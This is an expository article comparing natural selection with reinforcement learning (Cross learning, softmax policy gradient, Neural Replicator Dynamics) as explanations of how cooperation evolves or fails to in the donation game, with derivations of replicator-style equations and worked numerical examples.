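# Where gradient-based learning and natural selection diverge on the evolution of cooperation

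## Two processes that change behaviour, and the dilemma they face

In evolutionary biology, an individual cooperates when it helps another at some loss to itself. Examples range from the cells of a body to social insects and human societies. Cooperation is puzzling because an individual who accepts help and gives none does better than one who helps, and natural selection spreads whatever does better. Biologists have several answers. Computer scientists face a similar puzzle in explaining why an artificial agent that learns to raise its own reward would learn to help others when helping lowers that reward. Part of the mathematics is the same in both cases, but biologists worked out their answers for parents, offspring, mutants and populations, and training artificial agents may involve none of these.

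### Natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and parents pass their fitness on to their offspring, at least in part (inheritance). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. The conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well by cultural inheritance. He also noted that individuals need not compete for anything scarce: when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share. Molecules can meet the conditions too. In one experiment Lewontin described, RNA copied itself in a test tube containing an inhibitor, and a resistant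 mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) loosened the conditions further in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Fitness itself need not be heritable, as long as the trait is. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone leaves. Inheritance can also be imprecise, as long as parents and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. Nor does variation have to arise at random, since selection can act on variants that are already biased in a useful direction.

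Godfrey-Smith is stricter about reproduction. Suppose a disease kills individuals of type B faster than those of type A, and none of them reproduce. The proportions of the two types shift, but Godfrey-Smith largely accepts the view that such culling is only one part of evolution by natural selection. This distinction matters for learning because learning also shifts the proportions of existing behaviours without births.

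Much research on human cooperation models strategies as spreading through imitation instead of reproduction. In these imitation dynamics, individuals compare payoffs with their neighbours and copy the strategies of those who earn more, so a successful strategy spreads as if it had left more offspring. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental work that attributes about 62% of people's strategic choices to imitation, which leaves up to 38% unexplained. The review also points out that copying the best-paid neighbour requires knowing what the neighbours earn, whereas people mostly see only what others do.

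### Learning from reward

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes how a reinforcement learner learns from its own experience. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent then changes its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so that actions with good results become more likely. Because the agent doesn't know the value of an action until it tries it, it also has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best.

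In gradient-based learning, an agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In the policy gradient method, the agent estimates how its expected reward would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the reward most. Selection and learning both make highly rewarded behaviour more common. Selection does this by changing how many members of a population behave in each way, even if each member behaves the same way all its life. A gradient learner changes its own behaviour, so the process needs only one agent, which does not have to know what rewards others receive.

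Other agents complicate the loop. A common approach treats them as part of the environment, and an agent that improves its own payoff as if their policies were fixed is called a naive learner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this approach is exact while the other agents keep their policies fixed but fails once they learn too. Each agent's learning then changes the environment that the others are adapting to.

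### The donation game

The donation game reduces the conflict between self-interest and cooperation to two numbers. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
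|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

A player earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, because defecting avoids the cost. But if both players defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated. A game with this conflict is a prisoner's dilemma. In the general version, the gain from defecting can depend on the partner's move, while in the donation game it is always c. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* uses the donation game because it makes results easier to interpret, and notes that most of its findings extend to the general case.

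Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single encounter, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Gradient learning also leads to mutual defection. If a learner cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the learner's expected reward is 3y − x. Raising x lowers this reward at the same rate whatever y is, so a naive learner that follows the gradient cooperates less and less.

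Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973, uses a more demanding notion. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, a rare alternative cannot invade. Formally, a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of these holds:

- M earns less against S than S earns against itself.
- M earns the same against S as S does, but S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

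The first condition usually determines whether M can invade, since almost everyone an invader meets plays S. The second matters only when the first is a tie, and it depends on the few meetings in which the partner plays M. Defection passes this test because a mutant who cooperates even some of the time loses money among defectors, who earn 0 from each other. A lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2, so cooperation fails.

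### The replicator equation

Stability says where a population can rest. The replicator equation describes how it moves. The equation applies to a very large population whose members meet in random pairs, and it makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff:

rate of change of share = share × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff of the population)

Let x now stand for the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and so earns 3x − 1 on average, while a defector earns 3x. The population's average is 2x, because each cooperator adds a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 to the total. The cooperators' payoff minus the average is therefore (3x − 1) − 2x, or x − 1, and the equation becomes:

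dx/dt = −x(1 − x)

If cooperators start as half the population, they earn 0.5, defectors earn 1.5, and the average payoff is 1, so the cooperators' share begins to fall at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. It is 27% after one unit of time, 12% after two, and less than 1% after five. The average payoff is always twice the cooperators' share, so it falls from 1 towards 0, even though the strategy that spreads is always the one with the higher payoff.

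For any b and c, the equation is dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). The benefit b does not affect how fast cooperators decline, because random pairing gives cooperators and defectors the same chance of meeting a cooperator and so raises both payoffs equally. The equation also has a resting point at x = 1. A population in which everyone cooperates stays that way until a defector arrives by mutation or migration, because the equation only changes the frequencies of strategies already present.

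The x in this equation can also be one player's probability of cooperating, rather than a share of a population. Bloembergen and colleagues explain that Cross learning, a very simple learning rule, follows the same equation when its steps are small enough.

### Repeated encounters

Defection is less secure when the same two players meet again. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call the repeated game the most basic model of direct reciprocity, in which players return help for help. A strategy in this game is a rule that sets the probability of cooperating based on the history of play. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* explains that evolutionary models usually have two time scales. Players keep their strategies fixed during a game, and over a longer period they change strategies according to the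 payoffs those strategies earned. A learning agent can make the two time scales less distinct by adjusting its policy during a game.

The two families of strategies that matter most are reactive and memory-one strategies. A reactive strategy (p, q) depends only on the partner's last move. The player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated and q if the partner defected. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* treats these strategies as the points of a square, with always-defect (0, 0), always-cooperate (1, 1) and tit-for-tat (1, 0) at three of its corners. A memory-one strategy depends on both players' last moves, so it needs four probabilities. The table follows the notation of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), with the player's own last move first and the partner's second (C for cooperate, D for defect).

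| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. A generous tit-for-tat player does the same, but cooperates after a defection with probability q > 0. A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its own last move after a good payoff (3 or 2) and switches after a bad one (0 or −1).

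Suppose the game is repeated, continuing after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 per round, or 2/(1 − w) in total. An always-defect player who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Against tit-for-tat, defecting is therefore the worse choice when w exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 here. With w = 0.9, the reciprocator earns 20 and the defector 3. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors also does worse than they do. It loses 1 in the first round, gets nothing back and ends with −1, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation, but this calculation doesn't show how cooperation would start.

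Tit-for-tat also has weaknesses. It does not meet the strict definition of evolutionary stability, because an always-cooperate player among tit-for-tat players earns exactly what they earn, and the tie-breaking condition also ends in a tie. Unconditional cooperators can then accumulate by chance, and defectors can exploit them. Mistakes do more damage. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns retaliating, and each player's payoff alternates between 3 and −1, averaging 1 instead of 2, until one of them makes another mistake.

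Generosity ends the feud. A player can forgive with a probability of up to 1 − c/b, here 2/3, without giving a permanent defector more than a cooperator gets, since the defector would then collect 3 × 2/3 = 2 per round. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover differently. The one who defected by accident has earned 3 and defects again; the other has earned −1 and switches to defection. Both now earn 0, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. Win-stay lose-shift players are weak against a permanent defector, because they cooperate with it every other round. The defector then earns 1.5 per round, which is still less than the 2 that win-stay lose-shift players earn with each other.

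Tit-for-tat also has a subtler problem. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which examines learning agents with memory-one strategies, finds that it is not an equilibrium when players occasionally explore. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating now lowers a player's payoff by c and usually raises it by b in the next round. This trade-off is the same after every history, so the best reply is to cooperate in every round or, for a player who cares little about the future, to defect in every round. Copying the partner's last move is never the best reply. With rare exploration, only three of the memory-one strategies that never randomise can be best replies to themselves: always-defect, win-stay lose-shift, and grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting from then on. Always-defect is stable under all conditions.

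A repeated game has too many equilibria for a list of them to predict what players will end up doing. Under the folk theorem, which Garrido-Merchán restates for learning agents, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the other could hold them down to, which is 0 in the donation game. A learner whose policy ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory makes tit-for-tat possible. Which equilibrium a population or a pair of learners reaches depends on the process that changes their behaviour.

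### Five explanations of cooperation

Random pairing removed the benefit b from the replicator equation. An explanation of cooperation has to bring it back, by steering benefits towards cooperators more than towards defectors. Evolutionary theorists have five main ways of doing so:

- Kin selection: individuals help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes for helping, and such help spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost (Hamilton's rule).
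- Direct reciprocity: two individuals meet repeatedly, and each helps the other in return for help.
- Indirect reciprocity: helping someone earns a good reputation, and third parties help those who have one.
- Network reciprocity: individuals interact only with a few neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters in which they help each other.
- Group selection: groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors, even though defectors do better inside any mixed group.

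Taken literally, kin selection requires ancestors, and group selection requires groups that multiply. The comparison of 20 with 3 for tit-for-tat depends only on payoffs, which a single learner could discover by playing. Which of the five explanations require only that behaviour with higher payoffs becomes more frequent, and which require copying, mutation or a population?

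## Cross learning: one learner as a population of actions

When an agent plays the donation game against a single partner, its probability of cooperating changes, but it has no offspring and nobody copies it. Cross learning, a rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, changes this probability as natural selection changes the share of cooperators in a population. The match is exact on average, and in one limit it is exact even without averaging.

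### The rule

A Cross learner stores nothing except the probabilities of its actions. In each round it draws an action according to those probabilities, receives a reward u between 0 and 1, and raises the probability of the action it has just taken. If it cooperates with probability x, the rule is:

- After cooperating, x rises by αu(1 − x).
- After defecting, x falls by αux.

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one reward can move the learner. Cross's original rule has α = 1.

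The rule never makes the latest action less likely. Even a poor reward reinforces the action that produced it, though less than a good reward would. The learner doesn't compare its actions or keep a record of their rewards. It comes to favour the better action because larger rewards increase an action's probability more.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has payoffs from −1 to 3, which the rule cannot use directly. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 brings them into range. For a learner that currently cooperates half the time, a round has one of these effects:

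| Learner | Partner | Original payoff | Rescaled reward | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 0.75 | +0.375α |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1 | −0.5α |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125α |

If the partner also cooperates half the time, the four outcomes are equally likely and the learner's probability of cooperating changes by −0.0625α on average. With α = 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.49375 on average, although in any one round it may rise to 0.5375 or drop to 0.45.

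### From one step to the replicator equation

The same average can be worked out for any pair of probabilities. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y, and let E(C) and E(D) be the learner's expected rewards from cooperating and from defecting against that partner. With probability x the learner cooperates, and x then rises by αE(C)(1 − x) on average. With probability 1 − x it defects, and x falls by αE(D)x. Together:

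expected change in x = x × αE(C)(1 − x) − (1 − x) × αE(D)x = αx(1 − x)[E(C) − E(D)]

The learner's overall expected reward is xE(C) + (1 − x)E(D). Subtracting this from E(C) leaves (1 − x)[E(C) − E(D)], so the expected change is also:

expected change in x = α × x × [E(C) − the learner's expected reward]

This has the form of the replicator equation, with an action's probability in place of its share of the population. The learner never compares a payoff with the average, but that comparison arises from the algebra. Each time the learner takes one action, the other becomes less likely, and these shifts in opposite directions cancel unless one action has a higher payoff.

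In the rescaled donation game, E(C) = 0.75y and E(D) = 0.25 + 0.75y. Cooperation earns 0.25 less than defection whatever the partner does, so the expected change in x is −0.25αx(1 − x). At x = 0.5 this is again −0.0625α.

So far the result concerns only averages, and an actual learner moves at random. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the randomness disappears as the step size goes to zero. To see why, let one unit of time contain 1/α rounds, so that a learner with smaller steps takes more of them. With α = 0.001, a unit is 1,000 rounds. Over the first unit, a learner that starts at 0.5 should fall by about 0.06. The random parts of the 1,000 steps mostly cancel and typically leave a deviation of about 0.01. With α = 0.1 a unit is only ten rounds. The expected fall is about the same, but the typical deviation is 0.1, which is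 large enough to hide it. In general the deviation shrinks with the square root of α while the expected movement stays the same, and in the limit the learner follows a smooth path:

dx/dt = −0.25x(1 − x)

For a population playing the donation game, the replicator equation was dx/dt = −x(1 − x). The learner follows the same curve at a quarter of the speed, because the rescaling divided every payoff difference by four. With α = 0.001, a learner that starts with a 50% probability of cooperating falls to 27% after about 4,000 rounds and below 1% after about 20,000.

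If the partner is also a Cross learner, it follows its own equation, in which its rewards depend on x. Together, the two equations form the two-population replicator equation, in which each player is a separate population and members of one meet only members of the other. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and the learners' paths lay on top of the replicator equation's.

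Börgers and Sarin started from a model of learning that psychologist Robert Bush and statistician Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. They presented their theorem as a ["non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory"], under which a result about populations could also describe one individual changing its habits.

### Payoffs, steps and time

Garrido-Merchán gives three conditions for the theorem: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the step size goes to zero, and the comparison covers a fixed, finite period.

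Rewards outside the range can push a probability below 0 or above 1. With α = 1, an unscaled reward of 2 for cooperating would take x from 0.5 to 1.5. Negative rewards also make the latest action less likely instead of more likely. In a working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin report that when their conditions fail, the replicator equation still describes part of the motion, but probability matching also affects it. Probability matching is the tendency to choose each option about as often as it succeeds instead of settling on the best one.

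Small steps matter because very different processes all approximate the replicator equation when their steps are small. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three of them. In one, types reproduce according to their fitness. In another, individuals look at a random member of the population and may copy it if its payoff is higher. The third is exponential weights, a learning algorithm that scores each action by its accumulated payoff and makes high-scoring actions exponentially more likely. With large steps, the three behave differently even in a two-action congestion game, where an action's payoff falls as more players choose it. The reproducing population always settles at the equilibrium, the copying population may settle or become chaotic depending on the game, and exponential weights almost always becomes chaotic once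 the steps are large enough.

These instabilities arise because a large step overshoots a balance point between the two actions. The donation game has no such point, because defection has a higher payoff at every mixture. All three processes therefore move towards defection at any step size they allow, and the chaos that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found gives no reason to expect cooperation in this game.

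The limit on time matters more, because a Cross learner with a fixed step size can end up in a state the replicator equation never reaches. Suppose two learners start at 0.5 with α = 1 and both happen to cooperate in the first round. Each now cooperates with probability 0.875, and with probability 0.969 if both cooperate again. The chance of defecting shrinks so fast that they may never defect. Multiplying the probabilities over all rounds gives an 18% chance that both cooperate forever, although either would earn more by defecting. With α = 0.1, this chance falls to about one in six million.

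Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, proved a general version. If every reward is above 0 and the steps are fixed and not too large, then with probability one the players eventually repeat the same combination of actions for ever, and that combination need not be a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Under the replicator equation, the players' probabilities circle for ever, but two Cross learners with small positive rewards for losing would eventually stop on one side each, with one of them losing every round.

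Under the rescaling above, a cooperator in the donation game whose partner defects receives exactly 0 and learns nothing from it, so two undecided learners can get stuck in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but not in a state where one exploits the other. Adding a small constant to all the rewards makes that state possible too, because being exploited then slightly reinforces cooperation. The constant cancels out of E(C) − E(D), so it doesn't change the replicator equation and affects only the states in which learners can get stuck by chance.

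Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a close relative of Cross learning for a single learner in a fixed environment. It also ends on one action, sometimes the wrong one, but reducing the step size can make the chance of a wrong ending as small as one likes. Shrinking the steps over time also helps. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, showed that if players have been learning for long enough and their play is close to a strict Nash equilibrium (one where any change of action by one player lowers that player's payoff), they will learn to play it with probability one, staying near the replicator path as they do. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium. Accidental cooperation therefore results from large steps and does not explain in general why learners would cooperate.

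Biologists call the same phenomenon genetic drift, the random loss of types in small populations. A single birth or death greatly changes the shares of types in a small population, just as a single reward greatly changes the action probabilities of a learner that takes large steps. The replicator equation describes neither effect because it assumes a population so large that chance doesn't matter.

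### Two things called a population

In Cross learning, the population consists of actions inside one agent. Evolutionary biology is mostly about a population of agents, who live alongside each other and may differ. Several evolutionary terms have a clear meaning in both:

| Evolutionary term | Meaning inside a Cross learner |
|---|---|
| Population | The learner's policy |
| Type | An action |
| Share of a type | The probability of an action |
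| Fitness | The action's expected reward against the partner's current policy |
| Extinction | The probability reaches 0 |

An action whose probability falls to zero cannot return, just as an extinct species cannot. The learner never tries the action again, so it never receives a reward that would raise the probability.

Cross learning has no counterpart to birth, descent or invasion by a new type. Cooperation becomes more probable because the agent cooperated and received a reward, not because a new cooperator was born. An increase in probability has no parent or siblings, so Cross learning lacks the shared ancestry that kin selection depends on. The designer fixes the list of actions before learning starts, and the rule only moves probability among them. An action missing from the list is in the same position as one whose probability is 0. Exploration can keep known actions in use, but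 it cannot by itself add a new one to the list.

Evolutionary stability also needs care because its tie-breaking condition depends on meetings between two mutants, and two actions inside one learner never meet. The learner takes one action per round, and its partner's action comes from the partner's policy.

The game of hawk and dove shows that this can change the outcome. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two hawks fight and get −1 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove, which gets 0, and two doves get 1 each. In one large population with random pairing, hawks do better than doves when rare and worse when common, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves. For two Cross learners with small steps and suitably rescaled payoffs, an even mixture is unstable. If one learner plays hawk slightly more often than the other, dove becomes the better choice for the other, which makes hawk even better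 for the first. They end up as one hawk and one dove. In the donation game, the two versions of the replicator equation agree, because defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does.

The unit that reproduces matters within biology too. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) asked how the strategies that survive under the replicator equation depend on what individuals can inherit. An action that is never a best reply may survive if individuals can inherit only single actions, but if they can inherit mixtures of actions, only strategies that rational players could justify survive. If some individuals inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous generation, they do not necessarily drive out players who always use an inferior strategy. The replicator equation tracks population shares without specifying what is inherited, so a conclusion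 about one kind of population may fail for another.

### A society of Cross learners

Both populations exist at once in a large society of learners, where the mixture of actions differs from member to member. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) describes how the distribution of these mixtures changes over time in a society of Cross learners. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) derives an equation for this change that also covers other learning methods.

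Let d be one agent's probability of defecting, and let p(d, t) be the density of agents with that probability at time t. Each agent moves along the line from 0 to 1 at a speed v(d), which Cross learning determines: d(1 − d) times the extra reward from defecting. The equation is:

∂p/∂t = −∂(p × v)/∂d

It describes agents that move along the line but never appear or disappear. For example, the number with defection probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 changes only when agents enter or leave that interval. One equation thus replaces a separate one for every agent.

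Hu and colleagues applied it to a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for many players. If a share s of the society cooperates, a defector receives 1.5s and a cooperator 1.5s − 0.5, so defecting always pays 0.5 more. They started the agents with defection probabilities clustered around 0.5, and the society moved towards near-certain defection. The route depended on how the agents' probabilities were spread out at the start. The average defection probability rises at this rate:

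rate of change of the average = 0.5 × the average of d(1 − d)

An agent that is undecided contributes most to the change, and an agent that is certain contributes nothing. Two societies with the same overall level of cooperation can therefore learn at very different speeds. Selection among agents would have the opposite dependence. If agents kept their probabilities for life and reproduced according to their payoffs, the average would rise by 0.5 times the variance of d, so selection would need agents who differ from each other. The table works out both rates for three societies in which half of all actions are defections:

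| Defection probabilities | Rate through learning | Rate through selection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The two rates always add up to 0.125, the rate the ordinary replicator equation gives for a society with this much defection. Learning acts on variation within agents, and selection acts on variation between them. In the first society, where all agents are alike, the average follows the replicator equation through learning alone. In the last, each agent either always cooperates or always defects, so learning has stopped, even though half the agents could earn more by changing.

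That last society is one of many steady states that Hu and colleagues identified. Under Cross learning, any division of the agents into those certain to cooperate and those certain to defect lasts for ever, whatever the two groups earn, whereas selection would remove the cooperators. But an agent that starts out even slightly uncertain moves towards defection, so learning does not lead a mixed society into a cooperative steady state.

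Hu and colleagues compared their equation with simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs, and found that it described the simulated societies well in several kinds of game. It also worked for two other learning methods, one of them Q-learning, in which the agents kept exploring and defection levelled off at around 70%. Hu, Leung and colleagues later concluded in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* that the replicator model was unsuitable for large societies of Q-learners, and they replaced it with another equation for the whole distribution.

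The 2020 equation rests on strong assumptions. All agents use the same learning rule with the same settings, and agents with the same probabilities receive the same reward. Each agent responds to the society as a whole and does not recognise individuals. Hu and colleagues warn against applying the equation to societies with a structure, such as neighbourhoods. Several evolutionary explanations of cooperation rely on neighbourhoods, repeated meetings between the same partners, or personal reputations, so the finding that these learners defect does not count against those explanations.

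### Why the single learner defects

Selection and Cross learning lead to the same result when the donation game is played once with each partner, or repeatedly by learners that ignore the past. In Cross learning, b cancels out of E(C) − E(D), just as it did out of the replicator equation, leaving only the cost.

The equivalence therefore means that an agent will not come to cooperate simply because it learns within its lifetime instead of being replaced by better-adapted offspring. Any result that follows from the two-population replicator equation alone also holds for a pair of Cross learners with small steps over a limited time, even though the learners neither reproduce nor imitate anyone.

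The guarantee covers only a narrow class of situations. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that this line of work mainly concerns one-shot games, in which actions determine payoffs but do not change the situation the players face next. In these games, the partner's current action cannot depend on what the learner has just done. If it can, defecting may reduce the partner's future help, and b no longer has to cancel.

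## Policy gradient and the shape of selection

A Cross learner changes its action probabilities directly, while a policy gradient learner changes parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and calculates the probabilities from them. In the donation game both learners end up defecting, but the policy gradient learner follows a different equation, under which the probability of a rare action changes much more slowly.

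### Why rare actions recover slowly

The simplest policy gradient learner has one parameter per action, called a preference. The softmax function turns preferences into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between preferences. With two actions, a gap of 0 gives each a probability of 50%, and a gap of 4.6 gives the less preferred action a probability of 1%.

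Let x be the probability of cooperating and Δ the payoff difference E(C) − E(D). The learning equation follows in two steps:

- A small rise in the preference for cooperating raises x by x(1 − x) times as much, and each unit of x adds Δ to the expected reward. The preference for cooperating therefore changes at the rate αx(1 − x)Δ, where α is the learning rate, and the preference for defecting changes at the same rate in the opposite direction.
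- The gap between the two preferences changes at twice that rate, and x again responds by x(1 − x) times the change in the gap.

Multiplying these together gives:

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²Δ

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the same equation for learners that play several rounds per episode, with Δ summed over the rounds. The replicator equation for two actions is dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. With α = 1, the factors that multiply Δ compare as follows:

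| Probability x | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000002 | 501 |

A policy gradient learner changes the probability of a rare action slowly for two reasons. Changing the preference for the action hardly affects the expected reward, so the gradient is small. The resulting small change in preference then hardly affects the probability. A higher learning rate speeds up learning by the same factor at every probability x, so learning is still relatively slow when the action is rare.

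Suppose cooperation has fallen to 1% and then begins to earn 1 more than defection. It takes 4.6 units of time to reach 50% under the replicator equation and 54 under softmax policy gradient. From 0.1%, it takes 6.9 and 506. The gap widens because a rare gene with an advantage multiplies at nearly the same rate however rare it is, whereas a rare action's proportional growth is slower the rarer it is.

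In the donation game with c = 1, the payoff difference is always −1, so the slow updates delay the loss of cooperation but don't prevent it. A learner that starts at 50% cooperation still cooperates 13% of the time after five time units, whereas the replicator equation gives less than 1%. Policy gradient is also slow near x = 1. A learner that starts at 99% cooperation takes 54 time units to fall to 50%, and an experimenter who stopped early could mistake it for a stable cooperator. Russell and colleagues proved that a whole population of such learners converges to defection if partners change every round or never change, although some rules for choosing partners can change this outcome.

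*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) points out that the policy gradient step on the preferences has the same form as the replicator step on the probabilities. The two processes still differ, because the preferences have to pass through the softmax function, which adds a second factor of x(1 − x).

With three or more actions, how rarely a learner plays an action can also affect which action gains ground. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, give an example from rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays paper 90% of the time and the other two actions 5% each. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, scissors averages 0.85, paper 0 and rock −0.85. Suppose the learner plays rock 80% of the time, paper 18% and scissors 2%. Its preference for paper then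 rises about four times as fast as its preference for scissors, so scissors, the best action, falls further behind paper. Under the replicator equation, scissors would gain on both alternatives from the start. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the policy gradient learner still eventually reaches the best reply if the opponent's strategy stays fixed, and that the best action never loses ground in this way if the learner starts with equal probabilities.

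### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The slow recovery of rare actions matters most when the best action changes, as it often does when other agents are learning. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) isolates the problem in a version of matching pennies where the learner earns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round the learner sees what every action would have earned, so any difficulty comes from the learning rule, not missing information.

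Over T rounds, always playing tails earns 0.2T. The learner's regret is how far its total payoff falls short of the best fixed action's total. The regret of exponential weights, which scores actions by their accumulated payoffs, stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of T, even when Hennes and colleagues tuned its step size separately for each game length. When they added a third action that always loses, the regret of policy gradient grew in proportion to T, while that of exponential weights stayed constant.

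When the opponent switches to tails, the learner is playing heads almost every time. Its preference for tails rises slowly because tails is rare. Its preference for heads also falls slowly, because the rule compares each action's payoff with the learner's average payoff, which is now almost the same as the payoff from heads. The useless action adds to the delay because its preference hardly falls either, so some of the probability that leaves heads goes to an action that always loses.

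Hennes and colleagues removed one factor from the update. For a learner with one preference per action, the two rules are:

| Method | Change in an action's preference |
|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | α × the action's probability × (its payoff − the average payoff) |
| Neural Replicator Dynamics | α × (its payoff − the average payoff) |

In a neural network, the change takes one line of code. The programmer skips the part of the gradient that passes through the softmax and computes the rest as usual. When there is only one situation to learn about and the learner sees all the payoffs, the new rule is identical to exponential weights, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues also compared the two rules in two small poker games and a bidding card game, using neural networks and reversing the sign of the rewards during training. Neural Replicator Dynamics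 approached equilibrium faster in all three games.

These games are zero-sum, so they offer no joint gain from cooperation. But the same delay could affect a learner whose partner starts to reward cooperation only after the learner has almost stopped cooperating. In a one-shot donation game, where cooperation never becomes the better action, Neural Replicator Dynamics only makes the learner defect sooner.

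The extra factor in softmax policy gradient also makes its updates less noisy. Most learners see only the reward for the action they took, and they have to divide it by that action's probability to estimate fairly what each action is worth. A reward for an action with a probability of 1% is therefore multiplied by 100. In softmax policy gradient, the extra factor is the action's probability, which cancels this division. Neural Replicator Dynamics lacks that factor, so its updates are noisier. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) tested a family of rules between the two on a pair of single-agent tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole. None clearly beat softmax policy gradient. In the ball task the noisiest rule was the least reliable, and in the pole task the whole family did substantially worse.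 All the rules used the learning rate that suited softmax policy gradient best, which gave it an advantage, but the results suggest that fast recovery matters less when no other agent is learning.

### Why the natural gradient gives the replicator equation

An ordinary gradient step depends on how one measures distance. Softmax policy gradient treats a change of 1 in a preference as equally large everywhere, although such a change affects behaviour a lot at x = 0.5 and hardly at all at x = 0.001. The natural gradient measures distance by how much the action probabilities change, so it divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the parameter.

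For two actions, let z be the gap between the preferences. The expected reward changes with z at the rate x(1 − x)Δ, and the Fisher information of z is x(1 − x). Dividing one by the other leaves dz/dt = Δ. Because x responds to z at the rate x(1 − x), the learner follows:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ

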